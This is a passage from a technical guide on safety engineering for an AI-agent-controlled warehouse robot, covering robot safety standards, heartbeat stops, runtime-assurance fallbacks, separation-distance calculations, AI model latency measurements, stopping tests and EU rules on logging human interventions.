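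The previous edition, from 2011, required level d in Category 3 for nearly everything. In *Changes to ISO 10218*, Taczała (2025), a product manager for industrial robots at Mitsubishi Electric, lists level d with Category 3, SIL 2 and a PFHD below 4.43×10⁻⁷ among the new requirements. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two of the automation supplier's safety specialists about the draft, presents these requirements as alternatives. A SIL 2 function with a low enough PFHD would then not need the Category 3 structure, and the specialists wonder whether single-channel safety circuits will appear in robots. The warehouse robot's 2.0×10⁻⁷ is below that limit, but keeping two channels would be wise where a stuck relay could lead to someone losing a hand.

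Part 1 also has lighter requirements for weak robots, called Class I. IBF Solutions says these usually need only level b, and Taczała gives their limits as 10 kg of mass, 50 N of force and a speed of 250 mm/s. The warehouse arm cannot qualify because holding up a 10 kg tote takes 98 N.

For a robot run by an AI agent, the most useful addition may be "single point of control", a safety-rated function that, Universal Robots explains, lets only one source at a time command the robot. While a technician holds the teach pendant (the handheld panel for programming and moving the arm), no external interface can start a movement. Software that commands the arm through the programming interface needs explicit permission, and the technician can always take control back. An agent's tool calls would come through such an interface, so the safety of a technician with a hand in the gripper would not depend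 on the agent having that information. The industrial networks that carry data and input signals remain open, however, so the builder should check that the agent can't start a stored program by switching one of those signals.

The European versions became harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, but under the outgoing Machinery Directive. Before assuming that the presumption of conformity carries over to the Machinery Regulation, a builder should check the Official Journal for a new citation. Universal Robots' arms are still certified to the 2011 edition, and the company aims to certify them to the new one by January 2027.

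### Heartbeat timers and wireless stops

The validation signal that the Machinery Regulation requires for remote control is a heartbeat, a short message that one device sends at regular intervals. The receiver restarts a timer each time a message arrives and stops the machine if the timer runs out.

The timer setting is a compromise between stopping quickly and avoiding needless stops. Suppose the supervisor's console sends ten messages a second and the robot stops after missing three in a row. At 1.0 m/s, the robot travels 30 cm between the last message and the start of braking. If the wifi loses 1% of messages at random, three in a row will go missing about once per million messages. At 864,000 messages a day, that is almost one needless stop daily. Waiting for a fourth missed message adds 10 cm and reduces needless stops to about one every four months. Real wifi losses tend to come in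 bursts, so the builder should measure them on site before choosing the setting.

The process that plans the robot's movements should send the heartbeat itself, with a counter that rises only when it completes a cycle. If another process sends the heartbeat, it can keep sending "alive" messages long after the planner has frozen. Even a heartbeat from the planner shows only that the planner is running and the link works, so the messages will continue as normal if the agent mistakes a packer for a pile of totes.

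When a safety-rated stop is sent over a network, the safety devices at both ends treat everything between them as unreliable. They add a sequence number, a time limit and a checksum to each message so the receiver can reject any that are late, repeated or corrupted, including old messages left in a queue. PROFIsafe, a protocol that works this way, runs over ordinary industrial Ethernet, and Universal Robots supports it at SIL 2.

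Wireless emergency stops combine a button with a heartbeat, a signal that the handheld unit transmits continuously. The robot stops when it receives the stop message or when the signal disappears. IEC 62745 is the standard for such cableless controls. A flat battery or a steel shelf in the way also stops the robot, which tempts staff to switch the function off. A handheld unit that has no connection to the robot is also dangerous, because someone may grab it in an emergency and press a dead button. The unit should show clearly whether it is active, and staff should store spare units out of sight.

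A physical button on the warehouse supervisor's desk, with a safety-rated link to the robots, would be better than the icon on the screen. Each robot still needs its wired button, because a packer with a foot under the wheel can't reach the desk.

### A simple controller that can take over

A dependable system can also overrule an undependable one without stopping the machine. In runtime assurance, a complex controller runs the machine as long as a monitor finds its commands acceptable. If a command would lead to danger, the monitor hands control to a much simpler controller that engineers have been able to verify thoroughly. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out this idea in 2001 under the name Simplex. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, whose flight computers had a sophisticated new controller and a backup based on the proven control laws of the older 747.

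The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the complex one visibly fails, while the simple one can still bring the robot to safety. If the warehouse robot needs 60 cm to stop and travels 10 cm between checks, the monitor must switch when a person is still 70 cm away. It has to work out many times a second whether the robot could still get to safety after one more step. This calculation does not depend on why the agent is sending the robot to bay 14.

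With this design, engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup controller instead of the agent, which is a smaller but still demanding job. The monitor needs sensor data that the complex controller cannot alter. Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the agent. If control returns automatically as soon as the danger has passed, the agent may repeat the same command and the robot will jerk back and forth in front of the packer. Requiring a person's approval after several takeovers in a row stops this and alerts someone to the fault.

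The warehouse robot's scanner and brakes are the simplest form of runtime assurance, where the backup behaviour is to stand still. A gentler backup would slow the robot or steer it along a fixed lane. Runtime assurance is harder to apply to a robot that has no simple safe behaviour, such as a balancing humanoid.

Choosing a safe backup behaviour is also difficult in hospitals. Nandi (2026), in *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots*, reports on an article in *npj Health Systems* that includes runtime assurance among the safeguards for robots built on general-purpose AI models. The article's main medical example is SRT-H, a system that clipped and cut by itself on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. If a robot had to stop with a clip half closed on a living patient's artery, neither freezing nor withdrawing would be obviously right, so surgeons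 would have to define the backup behaviour for each step of the operation.

### Whether AI belongs inside the safety function

So far the AI has been separate from the safety function. Some companies now want to put AI inside the safety function, usually as a neural network that recognises people in camera images and triggers the stop.

In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), Michael Bearman accepts that AI can make warehouses more efficient but rejects making it responsible for their safety. Barez similarly calls for safety layers that do not depend on the robot's main model.

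The first engineering reason to keep AI out of the stop is that PFHD values only cover failures caused by broken parts. A neural network on flawless hardware can still overlook a packer crouching behind a stack of totes, and it will do so each time it receives the same image. A second copy of the network would make the same mistake, so it adds no real redundancy. ZVEI advises against pairing complex components of similar design for much the same reason. ZVEI also expects safety software to be readable, understandable, testable and maintainable, but nobody can read a neural network's millions of numerical weights in that sense. A long record of operation without an accident could in principle replace such an inspection, but demonstrating the rates in the table above would take an impractical number of hours.

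Companies that build AI-based safety perception answer that conventional sensors miss too much. Nvidia's *Robot Safety* argues that walls, loads and moving vehicles block a robot's view, and proposes cameras on the building that watch the whole area and slow or stop robots when someone enters. Its main example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers, running at full speed until a person crosses a virtual fence created by the cameras. This safety concept has passed an inspection by TÜV Rheinland, a German testing organisation. However, Nvidia sells the computers and software for such systems, and an inspected concept is some way from a certified product in daily use. The company is investing in the idea, and launched Halos for Robotics in June 2026, as Dotson (2026) reported in *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*.

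Nvidia has a point about blind spots. The warehouse robot's floor-height scanner misses a packer leaning over the bench every time, so its error is as systematic as a neural network's. Barez argues that robots need judgement of context, which AI models are bad at, because tilting a kettle is the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. But a laser scanner has no such judgement at all. Its advantage is that its blind spot is known and stays the same, whereas nobody can map the set of images that a neural network will misread. The builder can draw the scanner's blind spot on a plan and cover it with another safeguard, such as a light curtain along the bench or a fixed limit on the arm's reach.

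The standards do not settle the dispute. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that can be developed under existing safety standards, technology that needs additional methods to fill gaps in those standards, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. The testing company Nemko stresses that this technical report offers guidance and sets no mandatory requirements. The report therefore does not forbid replacing the scanner with a neural network, but a builder cannot certify the network against it.

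A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is due to follow. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. BSI says the specification covers the same three uses of AI, with specific details on machine learning. The work is unfinished. Part 3 was at the committee draft stage, with comments closing on 11 April 2026. A notified body that has to assess a self-evolving safety function under EU law therefore has little agreed text to use when assessing a neural network.

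A builder can get much of the benefit now by letting the network add stops but not relax any other protection. On the warehouse robot, a camera above the bench could be able to stop the arm but not to switch off the scanner or raise a speed limit. If the network fails to detect the packer, the robot is as safe as it was without the camera. If it detects a person who isn't there, the robot loses a few seconds, provided that the extra stop doesn't create a hazard with the load. The builder must not count this camera as protection for the packer at the bench, so the robot still needs the light curtain or the limit on the arm's reach.

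Nvidia's forklift, by contrast, drives faster when its camera system finds nobody in the trailer, so a person the system misses faces a forklift at full speed. This use needs the full evidence required for a safety function, including a failure rate that covers misread images as well as broken parts. Pairing the network with a conventional sensor helps only where both can detect the same person. Where a wall blocks the forklift's own scanner, only the network can detect someone, even if the circuit diagram shows two channels.

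## Calculating and testing how far the robot travels before it halts

Even a stop circuit that never fails can't protect a packer if the robot needs more room to halt than it has. The scanner's zone must be long enough for the robot to come to rest before anyone reaches it. A builder calculates that length, then checks it by driving the robot and measuring its stopping distance.

**Reaction time** runs from the moment a person enters the zone until the robot starts to brake. **Stopping time** runs from there to standstill. **Stopping distance** is how far the robot travels during both. Some data sheets use "stopping distance" for only the distance travelled while braking, so anyone who copies a figure should check whether it includes travel during the reaction time.

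The current edition of ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, defines "overall system response time" as the time from the actuation of the sensor until the machine achieves the intended risk reduction (ISO, 2024). For the warehouse robot, that is the reaction time plus the stopping time.

### The separation formula

In speed and separation monitoring, a safety function continuously compares the distance between a person and the robot with the required minimum, and slows or stops the robot before the distance becomes too small. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a system that recalculates this minimum every 0.1 s, so the protected zone grows as the robot arm speeds up. The system added 11% to production time compared with never intervening.

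The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. It now stands in Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025, a binding part of that standard, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026). Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, give it as:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

| Term | What it covers | How to work it out |
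|---|---|---|
| Sh | The person's travel until the robot is still | Walking speed × (reaction time + stopping time) |
| Sr | The robot's travel before it brakes | Robot speed × reaction time |
| Ss | The robot's travel while braking | Half the robot speed × stopping time, if braking is steady |
| C | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor reacts | Depends on the sensor and how it is mounted |
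| Zd | Error in the person's measured position | Measured, or from the sensor's data sheet |
| Zr | Error in the robot's measured position | Measured, or from the robot's data sheet |

If nothing measures the person's speed, the formula uses 1.6 m/s, or 2.0 m/s within half a metre of the robot. These speeds are for walking and reaching. ISO 13855 doesn't cover running, jumping, falling or people under 14, so a warehouse where packers run or children visit needs larger distances.

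The intrusion allowance C varies widely with the type of sensor and its position. For a light curtain, Bricher and Müller give it as 8 × (d − 14) mm, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. A curtain along the packing bench with d = 30 mm therefore needs an allowance of 128 mm. A scanner near the floor needs a larger allowance because it detects a packer's shins, and a packer who leans forward has hands and head well ahead of them. For a zone parallel to the floor, the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 set the allowance at 1,200 mm minus 0.4 times the zone's height, with a minimum of 850 mm. For a scanner mounted at 200 mm, that is 1,120 mm. The builder should take the current value from the 2024 edition's clause on parallel approach.

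Position errors grow with distance. When Bricher and Müller compared camera-based detection with a motion-capture system, methods that located individual body parts had depth errors of up to about 15 cm within 4 m. At 6 m, the error for some body parts exceeded half a metre. A slow system needs to detect people further away, where it measures their position less accurately.

The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 gives the separation distance as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z, according to Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855*. K is the approach speed and T is the overall response time, so K × T corresponds to the distance the person travels. DDS is the new name for the intrusion allowance, and Z covers supplementary distances. These terms are enough for a fixed machine, but the new edition also covers the approach speed of mobile machinery and separation distances that change as the machine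 moves.

ISO 13855 is a general standard, and a standard for a particular kind of machine takes precedence where the two differ. The more specific standard for the arm is ISO 10218-2. The builder should also check the stopping requirements for the base in ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks.

### Two distances for the same robot

Suppose the warehouse robot's scanner and safety controller take 0.1 s to react, and the robot then brakes steadily from 1.0 m/s over 0.4 s. The timings are realistic, since *Safe physical HRI* (2019) used 0.1 s and 0.43 s for a robot arm. A packer is walking straight towards the robot at 1.6 m/s.

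- The packer's travel is 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.80 m.
- The robot's travel before braking is 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m.
- The robot's travel while braking is ½ × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.20 m.

The total is 1.10 m before allowances, and the packer's own walking accounts for almost three-quarters of it.

Now suppose the brakes are the same, but a cloud agent has to notice the packer on video and write a "stop" call, which together take 2.0 s.

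- The packer's travel is 1.6 × (2.0 + 0.4) = 3.84 m.
- The robot's travel before braking is 1.0 × 2.0 = 2.00 m.
- The robot's travel while braking is still 0.20 m.

The total is 6.04 m. The delay accounts for all of the extra 4.94 m, adding 2.6 m per second. Slowing the robot to 0.1 m/s, with equally strong brakes, would only reduce the total to about 3.5 m, because the packer alone walks 3.2 m during the delay.

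The formula pessimistically assumes that the packer keeps walking towards the robot. If the packer stands still, the distances fall to 0.30 m with the scanner and 2.20 m with the agent. The distance with the agent is still too long for an aisle where people step out from behind shelving two metres ahead.

A stop command may therefore go through the agent only if nobody would get hurt if it arrived late or not at all. Examples include stopping because a customer has cancelled an order, a shift has ended or a bench is full. The safety controller should handle stops for a nearby person, a collision or a slipping load, because a late or missed stop could hurt someone.

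### How long AI models take to respond

Measurements suggest that 2.0 s is optimistic for many cloud agents. For *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) ran sessions of 100 commands in which a language model operated a humanoid's tools, with synthetic sensor readings instead of a real robot. They tested three small cloud models from 2024 and 2025 and one model running on a local graphics card.

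*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) timed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as it wrote a robot's movements directly as numbers, and compared it with π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), on 74 matched tasks. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 open VLAs on computers suitable for mounting on a robot. *IntentNav* (2026) describes a wheeled robot that used a vision-language model on a laptop to choose where to drive.

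The last column of the table shows the result of the separation formula with each time as the reaction time, using the warehouse robot's speed and brakes and no allowances.

| Model and setting | Time | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 on matched tasks (Du and colleagues) | 0.11 s, median | 1.1 m |
| VLAs on an Nvidia Jetson computer (Xu and colleagues) | 0.077 to 6.3 s, medians | 1.0 to 17.2 m |
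| Local language model (Bajrami and colleagues) | 1.26 s, median | 4.1 m |
| Vision-language model on a laptop (*IntentNav*) | 1.40 s, mean | 4.5 m |
| Small cloud models (Bajrami and colleagues) | 4.4 to 5.9 s, medians | 12.3 to 16.2 m |
| GPT-6 Astra on matched tasks (Du and colleagues) | 31.9 s, median | 83.8 m |

These measurements come from ordinary tasks, not stopping tests, and a model that only had to watch for people might respond sooner. GPT-6 Astra's time includes its reasoning and any extra look at the scene before it moves. For the middle half of its tasks, that time ranged from 4.8 to 46.8 s.

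The median delay is far below the upper limit that a safety function needs. In the sessions that kept the full conversation history, the slowest 5% of commands to the cloud models took longer than 8.5 to 13.0 s, depending on the model. In an earlier run without caching (reuse of text the model had already processed), Bajrami and colleagues saw the time per command rise from 17.6 s early in the session to 85.0 s near its end. They conclude that deterministic monitors on the robot must handle time-critical stops.

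Moving the model onto the robot removes the network delay, but the model may still be slow to respond. Xu and colleagues found that model size explained at most 15% of the variation in speed, and that the way a model generates its actions mattered much more.

A VLA can also take longer to react than its call time suggests. The fastest model on the Jetson returned its output in 77 ms, but each output contained 30 actions. At the benchmark's rate of 20 actions per second, that is 1.5 s of movement based on one set of pictures. If the controller carries out the whole batch before calling the model again, the robot will not respond for at least 1.5 s to a packer who appears just after the pictures were taken. A stop must therefore discard the remaining actions.

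*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting the age of the observation behind each action, measured from image capture until the action takes effect, and whether the simulator pauses while the model computes. In a simulator that pauses, an agent can seem to stop instantly because the simulated packer doesn't move during the computation.

### Published stopping tests

A robot can keep moving a considerable distance even when a stop command reaches it almost at once. *CoEvolve* (2026) reports a test in which the tester triggered a stop while two humanoids were carrying a load. The robots' software took up the command within about 15 ms, but the load moved another 0.47 m. The cause is unknown, and this single run is little evidence of how far such robots usually travel. However, it shows why a tester has to measure how far the load moves as well as how the robots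 respond to the command.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) breaks down the stopping time of a Unitree G1 humanoid in a Siemens test cell. The light curtain, safety controller, wireless link and receiver together took up to about 0.12 s. The robot then needed 0.3 to 1.0 s to reach a balanced standstill, so faster electronics would make little difference.

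Their worst-case total of about 1.1 s appears to use the wireless delay they measured, which was at most 39 ms. The link's watchdog timer allows up to 192 ms, and using that limit raises the total to about 1.3 s. This agrees better with their network tests, in which they cut communication in four ways, three times each. The robot stopped in 0.5 to 1.3 s and never fell, though twelve trials are too few to rule out a rare fall.

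*Decision-Level Multi-Sensor Coordination for Robust Navigation and High-Precision Planar Positioning*, a 2026 paper, reports a much shorter stop by a small wheeled robot. The researchers drove it at 0.5 m/s, above its normal maximum of 0.4 m/s, and suddenly put a transparent panel in front of it. An ultrasonic sensor triggered the brakes through a direct hardware signal. Over 20 trials, the robot took 48.2 ms on average to stop and travelled 1.42 cm.

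That result needs an independent check. Braking took 39.7 ms, which implies a deceleration of about 12.6 m/s², greater than the acceleration of free fall. Few wheels grip a floor that well, so the wheels may have locked and slid. The researchers used wheel encoders to time when the robot stopped, but encoders can't detect sliding. They also measured the final gap to the panel with a steel ruler and got 28.6 cm. This fits the reported distance only if the panel was exactly 30 cm away when the sensor triggered.

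Wireless stop buttons can be fast too. *Athena* (2026), a paper on a rescue robot, describes a home-made one that its builders switched 1,000 times in each of five settings. The signal took an average of 8 ms with a clear line of sight, 33 ms through a stone wall, and 249 ms with only the slower backup radio. The builders timed how quickly power returned after they released the stop, so these figures cover the radio link but not the braking.

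### Planning the test

The warehouse robot's tests need a fenced-off area and a light dummy on a rail that can move into the robot's path. Dark clothing on the dummy makes the test harder, because it reflects little of the scanner's laser light. The tester should look for the worst combination of conditions that the builder allows:

- **Load:** the heaviest tote, in the highest position in which the robot may drive with it. Some trials should use an empty robot, because the load changes how much weight each wheel carries.
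- **Speed:** the highest speed that the safety controller permits, and slightly more if the tester can override the limit safely.
- **Floor:** the smoothest and dustiest surface on the site, any wet area, and the steepest ramp, driving downhill.
- **Battery:** nearly empty and completely full. A full battery may be unable to absorb the energy that the motors feed back during braking.

These conditions can greatly change the separation distance. If a dusty ramp doubles the stopping time to 0.8 s, the distance rises from 1.10 m to 1.94 m before allowances.

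Each condition needs repeated trials to capture the longest stops. With 59 trials, there is a 95% chance that at least one is among the longest 5% of all stops. The builder should set the zone from the longest measured stop plus a margin, because an average would leave the zone too short about half the time. Even hundreds of good stops would not establish a performance level, which depends on much rarer failures.

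The dummy should enter the zone at random moments. Bricher and Müller triggered their system with a flashing lamp and found the longest delays when the lamp flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, because the system then had to do most of its processing twice. A tester who always moves the dummy at the same point in the scanner's cycle could miss the longest delays.

**Measuring from outside the robot** avoids relying on the system under test. A light beam at the edge of the zone can switch on a lamp when the dummy crosses it, while a high-speed camera films both the lamp and the robot. At 240 frames per second, a robot travelling at 1.0 m/s moves about 4 mm between frames. The tester counts the frames from the lamp lighting until the base, the arm and the tote are all still, and uses a tape to measure the distance from a mark on the floor.

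The camera's frame rate and the floor mark need checking first. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* points out that calibration limits the smallest deviation a check can detect, and that averaging does not lower that limit. If the mark is 5 cm out of place, every result will be wrong by 5 cm.

### Causing faults on purpose

The tester should then repeat the worst case with something broken. *A3P5 NEMESIS Integrated Rover Design for Environmental Reconnaissance and Robotic Sampling* (2026) lists stale commands, receiver loss, low voltage, sensor dropout, inconsistent wheel readings and controller resets as faults to try. It recommends recording both how long the robot takes to detect each fault and how far it moves. For the warehouse robot, the main tests are:

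| Fault | How to cause it | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| Network cut | Switch off the access point; in other trials, unplug its antenna or cable | Stop for the dummy within the normal distance; under remote control, stop even without the dummy |
| Agent frozen | Suspend the agent's process during a "goto" | Stop for the dummy within the normal distance |
| Agent stuck in a loop | Use a script that repeats tool calls without end | Stop for the dummy, and still obey a pause from the supervisor |
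| Scanner failed | Unplug it; in other trials, cover its window | Stop without waiting for anyone to appear |
| Command out of date | Hold back a "goto" for 30 s, then release it | Refuse the command |
| Voltage low | Lower the supply voltage while driving | Stop within the normal distance and keep hold of the tote |
| Safety controller reset | Interrupt its power while driving | Stop, and stay still until a person resets it |

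In one of Bajrami and colleagues' early runs, the camera disconnected while a person was nearby, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck in a loop, calling "stop" hundreds of times without finishing its reply. The robot no longer responded to further commands. The researchers then limited the model to 20 tool calls per command, and it reached that limit 21 times after that.

A trial passes only if the measured distance is within the zone. Confirming that the robot stopped is not enough, because a robot that loses its network connection could roll for three metres before stopping.

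### Testing again after a change

A new agent model can take the robot into conditions that nobody tested, even though the brakes are unchanged. The model might make the robot carry totes higher, route it down a ramp or command top speed more often. The earlier results still hold if the safety controller limits the robot to the tested speeds, postures and areas, but not if only the old model's behaviour kept it within them.

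After an update to the agent or the robot software, the tester can start with only the stops in the worst condition and the tests for a cut network, a frozen agent and an out-of-date command. The tester needs to run the full plan if any stop is longer than the original maximum, or if the safety controller, the scanner's zone, the drive settings, the brakes or the wheels have changed. If the builder relies on the agent's response time for anything, the tester also needs to measure it again, since a newer model may take longer to respond.

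A cloud provider may change a model without any action by the builder, so the builder should lock the model version where the provider allows it and otherwise run the shorter set of tests on a schedule. Brakes and tyres also wear even when the software stays the same, so the maintenance plan should include the full test.

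## Deciding what to record when a person intervenes

A tester can use a high-speed camera to establish how the warehouse robot stops, but nobody does this during normal work. When a packer presses the stop button, anyone who later wants to know what happened has to rely on what the robot and the supervisor's console stored. EU law requires some of this data, but its recording duties mostly concern software changes and the behaviour of high-risk AI, and no provision plainly requires a log entry for each press of a stop button. The builder therefore has to choose most of what goes into an intervention record.

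### What the law requires

Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation sets three recording duties. Under section 1.1.9, a machine must collect evidence of "a legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software, and of changes to the installed software or its configuration. It must also collect evidence of interventions in hardware that gives access to software on which the machine's compliance depends, such as the warehouse robot's network module. Section 1.2.1 requires a tracing log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, it also requires data on how software-based safety systems make safety-related decisions.

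The AI Act's logging duty is broader but covers only high-risk AI systems. Article 12, in the current text from Osborne Clarke, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

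| Provision | Applies to | What to keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, 1.1.9 | All machines, where relevant | Evidence of interventions in software and access hardware | No period stated |
| Machinery Regulation, 1.2.1, tracing log | All machines | Data on interventions; versions of uploaded safety software | Five years after the upload |
| Machinery Regulation, 1.2.1, decision data | Self-evolving machines with varying autonomy | Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems | One year after collection |
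| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk AI | Automatic logs under their control | At least six months |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk AI | Automatic logs under their control | At least six months |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Providers of high-risk AI | Technical documentation, not logs | Ten years after the system goes on the market |

Both periods in section 1.2.1 serve "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. A builder who also wants to investigate accidents or train supervisors should keep the intervention record in a separate store and state its purposes.

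The Commission has to carry Article 19 of the AI Act, which requires makers to keep logs under their control for at least six months, over into machinery law. It doesn't have to do the same for Article 26, which places a matching duty on companies that use the system. If a robot with a high-risk person detector writes its logs to the warehouse company's own server, the maker doesn't control them, so a duty modelled on Article 19 wouldn't cover them. The warehouse company would have no matching duty to keep them either. The two companies can agree in the purchase contract who will keep the logs.

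### Two meanings of "intervention"

In everyday language, a person who stops a robot has intervened in its work, and the Machinery Regulation sometimes uses "intervention" in that sense. Section 1.6.4, on "operator intervention", requires makers to limit the need for intervention and to make it easy and safe, for instance when freeing a jammed tote.

In section 1.1.9, "intervention" appears to mean getting into the machine's software or hardware, as a technician does when loading new scanner settings or an attacker does through an open port. The section is headed "Protection against corruption", and its distinction between legitimate and illegitimate intervention suits access to software much better than a stop button that anyone may press. The tracing log in section 1.2.1 also fits this reading, because its five-year period starts with a software upload. Pressing the stop button involves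 no upload, so the period would have no starting point.

Official guidance supports the same conclusion. The Commission's Machinery Expert Group (2026) planned in April to approve the guide to the Regulation chapter by chapter, and on 5 November it endorsed the chapter on cybersecurity and control systems. According to IBF Solutions, that chapter covers both section 1.1.9 and the tracing log under protection against corruption. In a separate article, IBF Solutions explains that EN 50742, the standard for section 1.1.9, is meant to stop unauthorised outsiders from compromising a machine's control functions. iTeh Standards lists evidence collection and the tracing log among the topics of the standard's March 2026 draft.

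The narrower reading is much more likely, though a wider one is arguable. Section 1.1.9 mentions intervention in the software and modification of the software separately, so an intervention must include something other than a modification. That could include a supervisor's pause, which travels through the robot's software and changes what the robot does next. But the wording also makes sense if the extra cases are logins, failed uploads and attempts to read protected data. The guide isn't binding, and the courts have had no occasion to decide because the Regulation doesn't apply yet.

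Some actions are interventions in both senses. If the agent hangs and an engineer logs in to the robot's computer to end a process that is still sending commands, the engineer has stopped the robot and also intervened in its software. A supervisor who lowers a speed limit because the floor is wet also intervenes in both senses. The builder can give the two log entries for such an action the same number so that an investigator who finds one can find the other.

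The duty to record decision data comes closer to requiring a log of stops. In a self-evolving robot, the safety controller that receives the button's signal may count as a software-based safety system. Its response to the button would then arguably be a safety-related decision, which the machine must record. The guide's new chapter doesn't settle whether it is, because it covers only points (a) and (f) of section 1.2.1. The ordinary warehouse robot probably falls outside the duty in any case.

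Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't mention stop buttons either. It requires logs to identify people only when they verify the results of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Still, if a supervisor halts a high-risk system because it is moving an arm towards someone, the provider would struggle to argue that the event was irrelevant to identifying risk. The provider could more easily justify not logging a pause made because the packing bench is full.

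### What the draft logging standards add

Two unfinished standards give Article 12 more detail. One is the European draft prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). National standards bodies have been reviewing it since 28 May 2026, and CEN lists a publication date of 30 May 2027. The draft deals only with logging, although Nannini and colleagues described the standard as covering human oversight.

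The draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances over time. Under a note to the definition, an expected change that does not occur is also an event. This is useful for a robot because the wheels' failure to stop after the supervisor presses pause becomes a separate event to log. The draft's examples include a digital input that switches from on to off, as happens when someone presses the red button.

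**Traceability** in the draft means that an authority or the provider can reconstruct from the logs how the AI system was functioning, well enough to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The provider chooses a level of traceability to suit that purpose, then answers set questions about each hazardous situation, including whether the possible harm is irreversible. If it is, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The AI Act's minimum of six months may therefore be too short for a robot that can crush a hand, since a dispute over the cause of an injury can take years.

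The draft groups the events to log by purpose. Some help analyze hazardous situations, some indicate a substantial modification, and others support monitoring by the provider or deployer. The provider determines which specific events to log for each product.

The other standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is international and more technical. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final draft stage. Smith explains that it supplies the technical foundation, while the European standard connects it to the AI Act and is meant to provide the presumption of conformity.

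CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970, lists what a log entry can contain: a time, a source, an event code, the data themselves and a severity. One example of an event code is "user override event". In its documentation, the provider must justify how relevant events are selected and how accurate the timestamps are, and explain what the system does if the log's memory fills up.

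The same draft calls a takeover a "transfer of control", meaning a handover of control points, the parts of a system's interface through which someone can control it. For the warehouse robot, the log could record that the supervisor took over the base at 10:14:02 while the agent kept the arm and the task plan.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrotechnical association, says that routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight, including interventions by users and operators, can each trigger logging under ISO/IEC 24970. The information to log includes error codes, recovery attempts, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. VDE's list doesn't include wheel speed, braking distance or the position of a load. The standard covers AI systems of every kind, from credit scoring to robots, so a builder could follow it and still not record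 how far a robot rolled before stopping.

### Earlier recorders for robots and vehicles

Robotics researchers have worked on recording robots' physical operation for about a decade. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems (2017)* describes the "ethical black box", a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder, but leaves open which data it should store, how often, over what period and how to protect privacy. *Robot Accident Investigation (2020)* recommends recording sensor inputs, motor commands, sampled joint positions and the AI's high-level decisions.

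*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. The standard has two features that the warehouse robot's builder should copy. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so a fault in the recorder can't interfere with a stop. The format also has separate fields for the value the software set for a motor and the value a sensor measured. After a stop command, the set speed drops to zero at once, but the wheels take another 0.4 s to stop.

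In other respects the draft suits a slow robot better than one that has to brake for people. Its suggested default is to record motors and short-range sensors every two seconds. The warehouse robot covers two metres in that time and could brake to a halt between two readings. In one example, a user's "Halt" appears as a text command at 27.1 s past the minute, and the next motor reading comes 0.9 s later. The command's entry has no field for who gave it or which device they used. A later "Run" command in the example has the same timestamp as "Halt". This is evidently a slip, but in a real log it would make the order of events hard to establish.

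The recorder also overwrites its oldest entries when full. One example contains 400 records, which would cover only about 13 minutes at one record every two seconds. Apart from the times and the checksum, nearly all the operational fields are optional, so a recorder could conform without storing any movement data.

Vehicle rules split recording between two devices. As Winfield and colleagues note, event data recorders are the most widespread black boxes outside aviation, and a technical standard for them has existed since 2004. They store data such as speed and braking in the seconds around a crash. For cars that steer themselves in their lane, UN Regulation No. 157 adds a data storage system that records when the automation was switched on or off, whether the driver ended it with a button, the steering wheel or a pedal, when the car signalled the driver to take over, and when it began an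 emergency manoeuvre or a minimal risk manoeuvre.

The reason codes in the vehicle rules are worth copying because they distinguish a person's deliberate takeover from the system disengaging on its own. But the rules' timestamps are in whole seconds, which is too coarse for the warehouse robot. It can receive a scanner signal and a supervisor's pause and come to rest within one second, and the timestamps wouldn't show which of the two stopped it. Its record therefore has to combine the vehicle's log of control with the crash recorder's measurements of motion, and use much finer timestamps.

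### The fields of an intervention record

| Field | What to store | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Person and role | A staff code; packer, supervisor, technician or visitor | Console login, or an entry made afterwards |
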